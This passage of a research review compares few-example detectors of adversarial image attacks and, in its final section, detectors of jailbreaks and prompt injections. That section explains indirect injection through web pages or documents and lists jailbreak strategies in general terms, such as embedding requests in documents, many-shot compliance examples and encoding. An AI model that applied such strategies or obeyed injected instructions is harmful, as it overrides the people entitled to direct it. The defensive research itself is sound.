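| Baseline++ | No | 48.5 / 48.9 | 53.4 / 55.4 | 43.1 / 45.2 | 91.8 / 94.7 |
| MetaAdvDet | Yes | 60.5 / 72.2 | 60.3 / 71.9 | 57.2 / 76.8 | 92.9 / 98.1 |
| PACA | No | 74.1 / 79.0 | 75.3 / 79.0 | 66.8 / 76.0 | 98.3 / 99.3 |
| PAD | Yes | 85.3 / 88.9 | 85.2 / 88.9 | 79.1 / 88.4 | 99.6 / 99.9 |

On CIFAR-10, both detectors trained on episodes beat the ordinary Baseline, PAD by more than 30 points. But PACA, which was trained without episodes, beats the episode-trained MetaAdvDet, so a detector can score well without episodes, and using them doesn't guarantee a good score.

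On MNIST with one example per class, Baseline also beats MetaAdvDet, by 97.9 to 92.9. Ma and colleagues had found the opposite, with MetaAdvDet at 0.987 and their ordinary detector at 0.812. Two changes could explain the reversal. Liu and colleagues' ordinary detector uses a deeper network than MetaAdvDet, while Ma and colleagues used the same small network for both. Liu and colleagues also started MetaAdvDet's one-shot inner learning rate for MNIST at 1 instead of 0.001.

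MetaAdvDet also scores lower on CIFAR-10 than in its own paper, at 60.5 and 72.2 instead of 68.5 and 79.1, even though Liu and colleagues kept the original settings there. They generated new adversarial images and filtered them more strictly, which may have made the test harder. Random variation between training runs could also contribute. A gap of seven or eight points between two papers is therefore weak evidence of which detector is better. PAD's lead over MetaAdvDet in the same experiment is 25 points with one example and 17 with five, which is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

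### The missing control

PAD differs from Baseline both in how it trains and in how it classifies, so episodes alone may not explain the gap between them.

A better control would take Baseline's trained backbone, discard the linear layer and label each query by its nearest prototype. Researchers could compare this control with the version of PAD that doesn't re-estimate the class centres, which lost only about a point on CIFAR-10. Any gap between the two would be a fairer measure of what episodes add.

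This control could still do well even though Baseline scored poorly. Baseline's AUC on CIFAR-10 is 0.55 with one example and 0.59 with five, so changing the threshold wouldn't help much. But the AUC depends on the linear layer, which learned to recognise the nine training attacks and was then adjusted to the new one in 20 small steps. The backbone's features might separate the new attack from clean images in a direction that the linear layer hardly uses, and prototypes could find that direction from the support set. Baseline++ can't show whether they would, because its final layer also starts from weights learned on the training attacks.

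A second version of the control should use ordinary training with each attack as a separate class. When all nine attacks share one label, training does little to teach the network how they differ, and those differences might help it recognise a tenth attack.

PACA's results are also hard to interpret because it has information that PAD and MetaAdvDet lack. One part of its network examines the pixels, and another uses the confidence scores of the classifier under attack. These scores can reveal an attack whose pixel changes are very faint. DeepFool, for example, stops soon after an image crosses a class boundary, so the classifier is likely to be almost equally confident in two labels. A classifier's operator can easily supply such scores, and Liu and colleagues suggest that future work add information beyond the image.

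Liu and colleagues also don't list the attacks used to train the version of PACA they started from, so it is unclear how new the test attacks were to it. On ImageNet, PACA's advantage over MetaAdvDet shrinks to 3 points of accuracy with one example, and with five examples MetaAdvDet is slightly ahead.

Ordinary training may do relatively better on attacks that resemble the training set. Liu and colleagues also tested AutoAttack, which combines several attacks including improved versions of PGD, and a composite attack limited by L∞ distance. On CIFAR-10, PAD lost its advantage and detected both less well than Baseline++, MetaAdvDet and PACA did. Liu and colleagues suspect the other three had overfitted to the kinds of attack they were trained on.

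### The wider dispute over episodes

Researchers in few-shot object recognition disagree about both parts of the method: whether adaptation matters at test time, and whether episodes matter in training.

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested whether a MAML-trained network relies on learning new features for each task. When they froze every layer except the last during adaptation, one-shot accuracy on MiniImagenet fell from 46.9% to 46.3%, and five-shot accuracy fell from 63.1% to 61.0%. They concluded that MAML succeeds mainly by reusing features from training rather than by quickly learning new ones.

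In Raghu and colleagues' experiments, the last layer has to adapt because the numbers assigned to the classes change between episodes. MetaAdvDet's labels are fixed, so it lacks even this reason to adapt. Liu and colleagues cite Raghu and colleagues' finding as part of their argument for focusing on features in PAD.

Feature reuse may be less useful when a new task is very different from the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) points to BOIL, which reverses Raghu and colleagues' experiment by adapting the earlier layers and freezing the last one. BOIL beats MAML when the test images come from a different dataset. A spatial attack is also quite unlike the attacks in MetaAdvDet's training set, so a detector may need to change its features to recognise one. Freezing MetaAdvDet's layers one by one would test this.

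Even if adaptation matters little, training on episodes could produce better features. Raghu and colleagues trained the same four-layer network in several ways, discarded the last layer each time, and classified queries by their cosine similarity to the support examples.

| How the network trained | MiniImagenet, 1 shot | MiniImagenet, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary classification | 39.7% | 54.4% |
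| No training, random weights | 32.9% | 43.2% |
| All episodes together, without adaptation | 26.5% | 34.2% |

MAML beats ordinary training by nearly 9 points with one example. Training on all episodes together did worse than no training, probably because the class numbers were inconsistent across episodes. Detectors with fixed labels don't have that problem, so this result shouldn't count against ordinary detector training.

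*On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning* (Laenen and Bertinetto, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion about methods that classify by distance. It argues that episodes waste data because a prototypical network in training compares queries only with support examples, ignoring the distances between two queries or two support examples. Its alternative, based on an older method called neighbourhood component analysis, uses the distances between all pairs of images in a batch.

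PAD leaves most of the possible image pairs unused in training. A one-shot episode has 2 support examples and 70 queries, and these 72 images form 2,556 pairs. PAD compares each query only with the support examples, so it uses 140 pairs, or 5%. A five-shot episode uses 700 of 3,160 pairs, or 22%.

Laenen and Bertinetto found that when they randomly discarded pairs from their own method, its accuracy fell to about that of a prototypical network using the same share of pairs. This suggests that splitting the images into support and query sets has no special benefit for these methods. They also trained the main alternatives with the same ResNet-12 and classified by nearest centroid each time.

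| Training | MiniImagenet, 1 / 5 shots | CIFAR-FS, 1 / 5 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, original episode settings | 59.8% / 75.4% | 69.9% / 84.0% |
| Prototypical network, best episode settings | 61.3% / 77.8% | 70.4% / 84.6% |
| Ordinary classification (SimpleShot) | 62.2% / 78.3% | 70.0% / 84.4% |
| Distances between all pairs | 62.6% / 78.3% | 72.5% / 85.2% |

Ordinary training followed by a nearest-centroid rule came within a point of the best prototypical network in every column. PAD's evaluation does not include this comparison. If the result were the same for attacks, PAD's advantage over Baseline would come mostly from using prototypes, and the episodes would be unnecessary.

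The two studies may disagree about ordinary training because they processed its features differently. Laenen and Bertinetto subtracted the average feature vector of the training images before making comparisons. Raghu and colleagues did not, and their network was also much smaller. This centring step had made a large difference to SimpleShot's ordinarily trained network, so anyone running the missing control for PAD should centre the features of both detectors. Otherwise, the test may be unfair to ordinary training.

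However, results from object recognition may not carry over to attacks. Chen and colleagues proposed Baseline and Baseline++ for object recognition in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification* (2019). Their experiments on MiniImagenet gave 48.2% for a simple baseline and 46.5% for MAML, according to Raghu and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 attacks, the same kind of baseline barely beats guessing, while MetaAdvDet does clearly better. A new animal probably resembles the animals in a training set more than a warped image resembles one containing faint noise. Laenen and Bertinetto also studied only methods that don't adjust their weights at test time, so their argument applies to PAD but not directly to MetaAdvDet.

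### Using general features instead: SimCat

If good features matter most, a defender could take them from a network that never trained on attacks. Moayeri and Feizi (2021) built a detector called SimCat this way in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*. It starts with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, using a method called SimCLR. SimCLR trains the network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph, such as different crops, and different features to different photographs.

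SimCat freezes this network and fits a logistic regression to its 2,048 features. The detector flags an image x if

w · φ(x) + b > 0

where φ(x) is the feature vector, w is a list of 2,048 weights and b is a constant. Only w and b need training. The fitting problem has a single best solution, so there is no risk of stopping at a poor one, and a penalty on large weights limits overfitting. There are no episodes and no earlier training on other attacks.

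Moayeri and Feizi chose SimCLR because distances between its features match human perception fairly well. They used data from an earlier study in which people judged whether an original and an attacked image looked different. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated at 0.85 with the distance between the two images' SimCLR features. These distances were also on a similar scale for very different attacks, whereas pixel distances varied widely.

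The table shows SimCat's accuracy, averaged over ten random choices of training examples. The first two rows are for photographs of house numbers. In the ImageNet row, a single detector has to recognise eight attacks, so five examples per attack means 40 adversarial images and 40 clean ones.

| Attack | 2 per attack | 5 per attack | 10 per attack | 25 per attack | 50 per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
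| House numbers, PGD with an L∞ limit | 77.3% | 82.5% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| House numbers, PGD with an L2 limit | 63.3% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet, eight attacks together | – | 68.5% | 71.5% | 74.3% | 76.5% |

Moayeri and Feizi report accuracy of over 85% on L∞ attacks with five examples in their abstract, but 82.5% in their results table. Either figure is high for a detector that had never seen an attack before those five. The type of pretraining matters too. When they replaced the SimCLR features with those of a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, accuracy on the same test fell by 13.9 points.

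The support set may have been easier to learn from than the episodes' support sets. Each adversarial image came with its unaltered original, so SimCat didn't have to separate the effect of an attack from differences in what the images show, such as a frog or a truck. However, Moayeri and Feizi report that unrelated clean images also work in practice.

These scores can't be compared directly with PAD's because the attacks and most of the images are different. Running SimCat on the cross-adversary benchmark would be a demanding test of episodes, since it would show whether training on 20,000 of them improves a detector more than general pretraining does. Newer pretrained networks, such as the DINOv3 model that Fleet starts from, would make the test even harder.

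Moayeri and Feizi also tested SimCat on attacks it had not trained on. Detectors trained on 100 examples of a single attack averaged 64.7% on the other seven. Detectors trained on five examples of each of seven attacks averaged 66.5% on the eighth, so 35 varied examples did slightly better than 100 examples of one attack. With 20 examples of each, the average rose to 71.1%.

Accuracy varied by attack. With 20 examples of each of the other attacks, it was 80.1% on LPA, an attack designed around perceptual distance, but 51.1% on C&W, about the same as guessing. Using more examples didn't help with C&W, where accuracy was 51.5% with five of each.

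## Image attacks absent from training

Papers call an attack "unseen" in three situations. The attack may be new to the detector, which receives a few labelled examples of it at test time. It may be new and come with no examples. Or it may be a variant of an attack in the training set, such as PGD after training on FGSM, or the same attack at a different strength. A variant can come with or without examples, so readers need to know how many examples of the attack the detector received in each test and which related attacks it had trained on.

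Research on network intrusion offers a good model for reporting how many examples of each attack were used in training. *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection*, from January 2026, labels each attack in its results as "meta-tune" if training used 5 to 50 samples of it, or "held-out" if training used none. MTL-RED, a rival detector in the comparison, has an AUC between 0.79 and 0.94 on four meta-tune attacks, but 0.60 and 0.76 on two held-out ones. The average over all six, 0.81, would hide this difference.

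The labels don't show which attacks are related. MTL-RED did worst on a flood of traffic from a tool called HOIC, although the meta-tune group included two other denial-of-service attacks. The table's figures for botnet attacks are also inconsistent. It gives the paper's own detector a precision of 0.952, a recall of 0.984 and an F1 of 0.853, but that precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.968.

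### MetaAdvDet, attack by attack

Ma and colleagues give MetaAdvDet one or five labelled examples of each test attack, so their results apply only to new attacks for which labelled examples are available. They report separate CIFAR-10 scores for three of the five test attacks. Each cell shows the one-shot F1 followed by the five-shot F1. Clean is the positive class, so a detector that labels every input clean scores 0.667.

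| Detector | Spatial transformation | Semantic (photographic negative) | NewtonFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | 0.498 / 0.599 | 0.488 / 0.644 | 0.511 / 0.664 |
| DNN (balanced) | 0.529 / 0.589 | 0.529 / 0.657 | 0.542 / 0.670 |
| NeuralFP | 0.708 / 0.696 | 0.698 / 0.700 | 0.696 / 0.696 |
| TransformDet | 0.633 / 0.660 | 0.662 / 0.688 | 0.658 / 0.716 |
| MetaAdvDet | 0.811 / 0.920 | 0.763 / 0.855 | 0.647 / 0.735 |

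MetaAdvDet clearly detects the spatial attack. Judging from its scores, its accuracy is roughly 77–84% with one example and 91–93% with five. For the photographic negative, the ranges are 69–81% with one example and 83–87% with five.

On NewtonFool with one example, NeuralFP and TransformDet both score higher than MetaAdvDet, whose F1 of 0.647 is compatible with any accuracy from 48% to 74%. Their lead doesn't mean much, though. NeuralFP's scores stay between 0.696 and 0.708 across all attacks and numbers of examples, as one would expect from a detector that calls most images clean and chooses its threshold to maximise F1. With five examples, MetaAdvDet moves ahead at 0.735, but this still implies an accuracy of only between 64% and 79%.

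The benchmark averages allow a rough estimate of MetaAdvDet's scores on the two missing attacks, EAD and DeepFool. If all five test attacks come up equally often, the overall scores of 0.685 with one example and 0.791 with five imply that EAD and DeepFool together average about 0.60 and 0.72, respectively. Both averages are lower than the NewtonFool scores, which is surprising for EAD because MetaAdvDet had trained on the closely related C&W attack.

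Ma and colleagues conclude that their detector is particularly effective on attacks that look quite different from the training attacks. The scores are consistent with this, but the two unfamiliar attacks are also the two most conspicuous, which is the more likely explanation. Testing the detector on a faint attack from a new family would distinguish between these explanations.

### Why faint changes need more examples

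A simple model shows why size matters so much when examples are scarce. Suppose that a detector describes each image by n features, and that each feature varies randomly from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. An attack shifts every image by a distance d in the same direction. The detector averages s examples of each class and assigns a query to the nearer average. Its accuracy is then approximately

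Φ( (d²/2) / √(2n/s + n/s² + (1 + 1/s)d²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table uses 100 features. In the last column, the detector already knows the direction of the shift and the midpoint between the classes, and doesn't need examples.

| Size of the shift | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class | Direction already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3 | 60% | 73% | 93% |
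| d = 6 | 82% | 97% | 99.9% |

With one example of each class, most of the difference between the two images is unrelated to the attack, so only a large shift stands out. Five examples of the faint attack help less than one example of the strong attack. MetaAdvDet's results show the same pattern, with a lower five-shot score on NewtonFool than one-shot score on the spatial attack.

The last column shows how training on other attacks could help. A detector that has already learned the direction of the shift can find even the faint attack most of the time. But real attacks don't shift every image in the same direction, and a direction learned from one attack may be wrong for the next.

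### PAD on attacks newer than its training set

Liu and colleagues tested PAD on AutoAttack and on composite adversarial attacks (CAA), again with one or five labelled examples. AutoAttack combines improved versions of PGD with FAB, which looks for a small perturbation, and Square Attack, which queries the classifier. CAA searches among 32 attack algorithms for an effective sequence. The L∞ version they used runs an attack called MT twice and then a version of C&W. The L2 version combines MT, PGD and a third method, and an unrestricted version adds artificial fog twice before running SPSA.

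These attacks are newer than the ones PAD was trained on, but most belong to families already in its training set, which included PGD, C&W and SPSA. The fog attack is the clearest exception. The tests are therefore mainly evidence about detecting new variants of known attacks from a few examples.

Liu and colleagues attribute the better performance of Baseline++, MetaAdvDet and PACA over PAD on AutoAttack and the L∞ composite on CIFAR-10 to overfitting to familiar types of attack. Overfitting could explain why Baseline++ does well here but little better than guessing on the main benchmark. It doesn't explain why PAD does badly, since PAD trained on the same L∞ attacks as Baseline++ and MetaAdvDet. PACA's use of the classifier's confidence scores doesn't fully explain the results either, because Baseline++ and MetaAdvDet beat PAD without those scores.

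I suspect the prototypes are responsible. Baseline++ and MetaAdvDet start each test with a final layer that already separates known attacks from clean images, and a few gradient steps don't erase that separation. PAD keeps its trained features but rebuilds the boundary between the classes from the support set and the queries. Rebuilding the boundary helps with an unfamiliar attack but wastes information about a familiar one. If this is right, an operator should keep an ordinary detector for known attacks and run PAD alongside it.

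The ranking of detectors changes with the dataset. On the ImageNet subset, PAD did best on AutoAttack and all the composites, and it beat PACA by more than 20 points on EAD. It lost only to MetaAdvDet on the semantic attack, perhaps because Liu and colleagues designed PAD's first layer to preserve faint noise, which isn't needed to detect a photographic negative. On MNIST, MetaAdvDet did much worse than the other detectors on the spatial attack, even though it had done best on that attack in Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. A good result on one attack may therefore not hold for the same attack on other images.

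Some of these tests also cover only a minority of attack attempts, because the detectors' scores exclude attacks that failed to fool the classifier. AutoAttack fooled the MNIST classifier 40% of the time, and the L2 composite fooled the ImageNet classifier 27% of the time.

### The same attack at a different strength

A new variant can defeat a detector completely, even though it sounds like the easiest of the three situations. The clearest evidence is in *Detecting High-Resolution Adversarial Images with Few-Shot Deep Learning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Despite the title, the method doesn't use episodes, and "few" means 1,000 adversarial images instead of the usual 25,000.

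Their method uses the 1,000 images to make imitations:

1. Count how often each noise value occurs in the real adversarial images, separately for smooth and textured areas.
2. Fit probability distributions to these counts.
3. In every training pass, draw fresh random noise from the distributions and add it to clean photographs.
4. Compress each image as a JPEG, decompress it, and give the detector only the difference between the two versions.
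5. Add the real adversarial images in the last 10 of 30 passes.

The fresh noise limits overfitting, and the JPEG step removes most of the picture's content. When test and training images came from the same attack, a ResNet-34 trained this way was 98.7% accurate on FGSM, 96.2% on DeepFool and 91.1% on C&W. The best competing method, with 25,000 real examples, reached 99.6%, 99.1% and 95.0%.

Zhao and colleagues trained detectors at one perturbation strength and tested them at others. Strength is the largest permitted change to a pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255.

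| Strength in training | Strength in testing | FGSM accuracy | FGSM attacks caught | BIM accuracy | BIM attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.4% | 99.97% |
| 8 | 4 | 86.9% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 51.1% | 3.2% | 85.9% | 83.3% |

The FGSM detector trained at strength 8 is almost perfect at that strength, but it misses 97% of FGSM inputs at strength 2. A detector trained on the weaker attack works well on the stronger one. Metzen and colleagues noticed the same asymmetry in 2017.

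The asymmetry also appears between attacks. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate detector on each attack and tested it on the others without giving it examples of them. Detectors trained on C&W or Brendel, two of the hardest attacks to detect, transferred best, while those trained on FGSM or Bandits, which are easy to detect, transferred badly. A detector trained only on C&W was 3.7 points more accurate on Brendel than one trained on all eight attacks, including Brendel. Zhao and colleagues think the detector trained on all eight learned mainly from the easy examples.

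These results suggest that adding weaker versions of the training attacks to the episodes may improve transfer more than adding another strong attack. In Zhao and colleagues' final test, the mixed detector is 84–97% accurate on all eight attacks, but all eight were in its training set, so the result isn't evidence about unseen attacks.

### Detectors that receive no examples

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 are designed to detect a new attack without labelled examples of it. Three use CLIP or similar models, which are trained on captioned images to produce similar features for an image and text that matches it.

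#### Fine-tuned CLIP

*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* trains a small adapter on image features from a frozen CLIP model, along with learnable prompts for the "clean" and "adversarial" classes. The detector has 0.59 million trainable parameters, compared with 11.2 million for a ResNet-18. In the experiments, it is trained on one of eight attacks and tested on the other seven, using photographs of faces.

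Seven of the eight attacks are FGSM or close variants of it, so nearly all of these results measure detection of new variants that the detector had no examples of. The exception is TIPIM, which alters a photograph to hide a person's identity from face recognition. After training on FGSM, the detector still reached 94.5% accuracy on TIPIM, although its F1 of 84% looks like a large drop.

Such a gap is possible only if one class greatly outnumbers the other. The same detector made almost no errors on FGSM, so if the clean test images didn't change, nearly all the new errors must be missed attacks. The two figures then imply that only about 7% of the test images are clean and that the detector missed about 6% of the TIPIM images. The drop is therefore smaller than the F1 suggests. In a second experiment, which apparently used stronger perturbations, the drop almost disappeared and the F1 on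 TIPIM was 98.8%.

#### FeatureLens

In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) label images with a small classifier instead of large networks. The classifier uses 51 numbers computed from each image: 9 describe its frequencies, 39 its brightness gradients and 2 its edges and texture, and 1 measures its distance from a set of normal images. They train the classifier on one of four sources and test it on the others. The sources are the FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet photographs.

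The best version, which uses decision trees, averages about 95% accuracy on sources absent from training, while neither of two rival detectors averages more than 86%. Results are weakest on DAmageNet, where a small neural network trained on C&W scores 86.2%, the lowest score for any version. That test is closer to facing a new attack without examples than switching between FGSM and PGD, which tests a new variant of the same attack.

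That lowest score comes with an AUC of 99.2%. The detector still ranks nearly all adversarial images above nearly all clean ones, but the threshold it learned from C&W is in the wrong place. A few labelled images from the new source might be enough to correct the threshold, without changing the features or training on episodes.

Yang and colleagues also report 86.8% to 98.2% accuracy on images that jailbreak vision-language models, and stronger perturbations were again easier to detect. They call this a new attack, but they split these images into training and test sets, so the detector may have seen the attack during training.

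#### Zero-example detection with CLIP

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents A4D, a detector trained without any attacks. A4D measures how similar an image's CLIP features are to those of ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". From 200 clean images, it learns the usual range of each similarity and the direction in which the ten similarities vary most. A new image's score is its position along that direction.

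A4D was tested on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, using attacks on four classifiers. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across the four classifiers. It also includes one of the baselines, a simple wavelet estimate of how noisy the image is.

| Attack | A4D | Wavelet noise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.938–0.996 | 0.941–0.996 |
| PGD | 0.954–0.997 | 0.873–0.974 |
| AutoAttack | 0.968–0.998 | 0.877–0.977 |
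| BIM | 0.832–0.994 | 0.699–0.904 |
| Square Attack | 0.936–0.982 | 0.569–0.705 |
| C&W | 0.628–0.863 | 0.504–0.509 |
| DeepFool | 0.635–0.856 | 0.500–0.506 |

Measuring noise detects FGSM about as well as A4D does, so a high score on FGSM at 8/255 strength is weak evidence that a detector is good. C&W and DeepFool are much better tests. The wavelet method performs at chance on both, while A4D is well above chance but far from reliable. SimCat also performed poorly on C&W.

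Krakover and colleagues offer an explanation besides the size of the changes. They found that C&W and DeepFool concentrate their changes along the edges of objects, while the other attacks look more like random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to. Changes along edges may resemble ordinary image detail.

A4D is the strongest case here for detecting new attacks with no examples, but attacks did influence its design. Krakover and colleagues chose the phrases by hand based on how well they worked on a validation set. The obvious phrase "A noisy image" hardly separated clean images from attacked ones. Krakover and colleagues also used attacked images to choose how to combine the ten similarities, and the scores from that comparison are identical to their main results for the same classifier. The choice of combination method made little difference, since the next-best method averaged 0.915 instead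 of 0.925. The hand-picked phrases are a bigger concern, and a fair test would use an attack that played no part in choosing them.

#### Response profiles

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* also compares images with general phrases, but it trains a small network on the results. The network receives several summaries of the similarities:

- their distribution over seven categories of phrase
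- whether related phrases get similar scores
- how far the scores are from those of clean images
- how much they change when the image is slightly altered

The detector retains substantial performance on attacks absent from its training, even without being given any examples of them. Some of the evaluated attacks, such as PGD and MI-FGSM, are closely related, so part of this result may reflect transfer between variants. The paper also includes a flow-based attack, which moves pixels instead of adding noise. This makes it more similar to the spatial attack in Ma and colleagues' benchmark than any attack in the other three papers.

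The attacker targets the same vision-language model that supplies the detector's features, so a successful attack has to change those features. This makes the task easier than A4D's, which is to detect perturbations designed for a different network.

### No direct comparison with few-shot detectors

None of these four papers compares its detector with MetaAdvDet, PAD or any other few-shot detector on the same test. The fine-tuned CLIP detector's only outside baseline is a ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues use two baseline detectors that examine the protected classifier's behaviour. Krakover and colleagues compare their detector with noise estimates and an older method based on the classifier's features, and the response-profile paper uses a confidence score and detectors based on feature geometry as baselines.

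An indirect comparison between PAD and A4D suggests that a few examples, together with training on related attacks, do help with faint perturbations. PAD's average AUC on the five CIFAR-10 test attacks is 0.887 with one example and 0.928 with five. Assuming again that all five attacks come up equally often, its average on the three faint ones (EAD, DeepFool and NewtonFool) must be at least 0.81 with one example and 0.88 with five, even if it is perfect on the spatial and semantic attacks. A4D's scores on C&W and DeepFool range from 0.63 to 0.86. But the images, the target classifiers and some of the attacks differ, so the difference in scores could have other causes.

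A direct test would be easy to run on the cross-adversary benchmark. A4D and the other zero-example detectors could label the queries without the support sets, and PAD could label the same queries with them. In a second run, the zero-example detectors should use the support sets only to adjust their thresholds. If they then matched PAD, the examples would be useful but the 20,000 training episodes would be unnecessary.

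## Few-example detection of jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak makes a language model do something it would otherwise refuse, whereas a prompt injection replaces the instructions of an application built on the model with the attacker's own. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the new instructions into the application. In an indirect one, the attacker puts them in a web page or document that the application later reads, so they can affect an innocent user. An injected instruction, such as a request to forward an email, may look harmless on its own. It is an attack because it comes from someone with no right to give it, and a detector may not be able to tell who gave it from the wording.

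Researchers have hardly used episodic meta-learning to detect jailbreaks or prompt injections. Searches found no detector from 2025 or 2026 that trains on episodes of either, though one may exist. The most similar research is the 2025 work on anomalies in human language, which trained on episodes of unusual texts.

One likely reason is that text is easy to generate. A defender with one jailbreak can ask a language model to write hundreds more in the same style, while a defender with one attacked photograph can't easily make more without the attack's code. Defenders of language models therefore tend to generate variants of the attacks they have seen, retrain their detectors often, or compare each new prompt with stored ones.

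A few detectors use no attack examples. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one for models that accept images as well as text. On each of three models, its AUC averaged between 0.97 and 0.98 over five attacks. However, the safe inputs came from a different benchmark than the attacks, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the datasets.

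### Writing variants of one example

Rapid Response, the method of Peng and colleagues, starts from a single example of each jailbreak strategy. The version that worked best has four steps:

1. Observe one successful jailbreak for each strategy.
2. Ask a language model to summarise how the example works, then to write a jailbreak in the same style for a different harmful request. Do this up to 1,000 times per strategy.
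3. Fine-tune an input classifier on the observed jailbreaks, their variants and ordinary chatbot queries. Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to screen prompts.
4. Set the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses harmless queries about as often as before.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six attack strategies and three protected models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One test set contained new attacks that used the same strategies on different harmful requests, and a second contained attacks that used altered versions of the strategies. After one example per strategy, the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on the first set and more than 15 on the second.

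| Strategy, in general terms | How the altered version differs |
|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the request until it works | Disguises some of the words |
| The request sits inside a document for the model to complete | Uses a different kind of document |
| The prompt asks for a warning label instead of a refusal | Adds another instruction that works against refusal |
| The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | Contains more of them |
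| The conversation leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| The request is in code | Uses a different code |

The second set contains only variants of strategies the classifier was trained on. Two of the alterations also resemble other strategies in the training data, because the document strategy already includes disguised words and encoding is a strategy of its own. The 15-fold cut is therefore evidence that the classifier can handle modified versions of known jailbreaks, but it doesn't show whether the classifier can handle a seventh strategy. Peng and colleagues published their benchmark, so other researchers could test a new strategy by leaving one out of the fine-tuning and then attacking with it.

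Much of the method's success comes from the variants. With one example per strategy and no variants, the attack success rate averaged 12% across the two test sets. With 1,000 variants per strategy, it averaged about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size by repeating texts when they had few or no variants, so the improvement comes from more varied examples rather than more training. If undefended attacks succeed about equally often on both test sets, the 1.3% average corresponds to roughly 0.2% on the same strategies and 2.4% on the altered ones.

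The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that generated them. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest, in a range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, although not every switch to a stronger model helped. Extra variants help here because the test attacks use the same strategies, and they would probably help less against a new strategy.

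Peng and colleagues also tested four other defences that use the same examples and variants.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes text patterns that match the jailbreaks and refines them against harmless prompts | More than a 15-fold cut on the same strategies after one example, but much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | Logistic regression on features from a text-embedding model | Also much weaker on altered strategies |
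| Few-shot guard | Puts the five most similar stored jailbreaks or variants in the guard model's own prompt | Lost less on altered strategies, but did worse than fine-tuning |
| Defence prompt | Adds a suffix to the user's prompt that is meant to neutralise the attack | Beat fine-tuning when there were no variants, but gained little from adding them |

The few-shot guard most resembles a meta-learning episode, because it takes labelled examples as input at test time and keeps its weights fixed. The embedding classifier resembles SimCat, the image detector that fits a logistic regression to general features. Fine-tuning the whole guard worked better than either, which suggests that, with enough generated text, adapting from a few examples becomes an ordinary training problem.

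The fine-tuned guard refused only slightly more harmless queries than the original. Peng and colleagues caution that this result partly reflects their data. They took the harmless queries for both training and testing from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat, so fine-tuning also adapted the guard to WildChat queries.

Rapid Response learns from jailbreaks that have already worked, so it lets the first attacks through. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where one answer could do serious damage. The operator also has to find the first example. In the paper's benchmark, a language model identifies successful attacks by evaluating the outputs afterward.

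*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail in commercial use at the security company Sangfor. A team there looks for new jailbreak techniques itself, using customer reports, internal testing, preprints and security forums, because it considers automatic detection of new techniques unreliable. For each technique, the team writes a description and gathers at least 30 examples. One AI agent turns these into reusable rewriting steps and applies the steps to stored prompts to produce training data, and a second agent screens the results. The method is close to Peng and colleagues', but it starts from at least 30 examples instead of one.

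### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Guard models need updates because attackers can disguise requests that the guard would otherwise recognise. In a small test in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe requests. It blocked considerably fewer of the same requests after the researchers encoded them, rewrote them as code or placed them in a jailbreak template. AdaptiveGuard uses continual learning to update the guard as each new attack appears.

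Regular updates usually require a regular supply of human labels, but Piet and colleagues found a way to avoid this for jailbreaks that change gradually. Without updates, their detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, so they retrained it every week. People labeled the first month of prompts. After that, the detector labeled each week's new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on everything collected so far, treating its labels as correct.

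| Detector | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and using human labels did no better.

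Retraining a detector on prompts it has labelled itself works only if jailbreaks change slowly. Suppose the detector recognises any jailbreak within a distance of 1 from one in its training data, and jailbreaks move 0.2 further from the originals each week. Without retraining, the detector starts to miss them after five weeks. With weekly retraining, it labels each week's jailbreaks correctly and extends its range by another 0.2, so it keeps up. But if attackers switch to a method at a distance of 3, the detector labels the new attacks harmless and trains on those labels, which makes it less likely to catch the attacks the following week.

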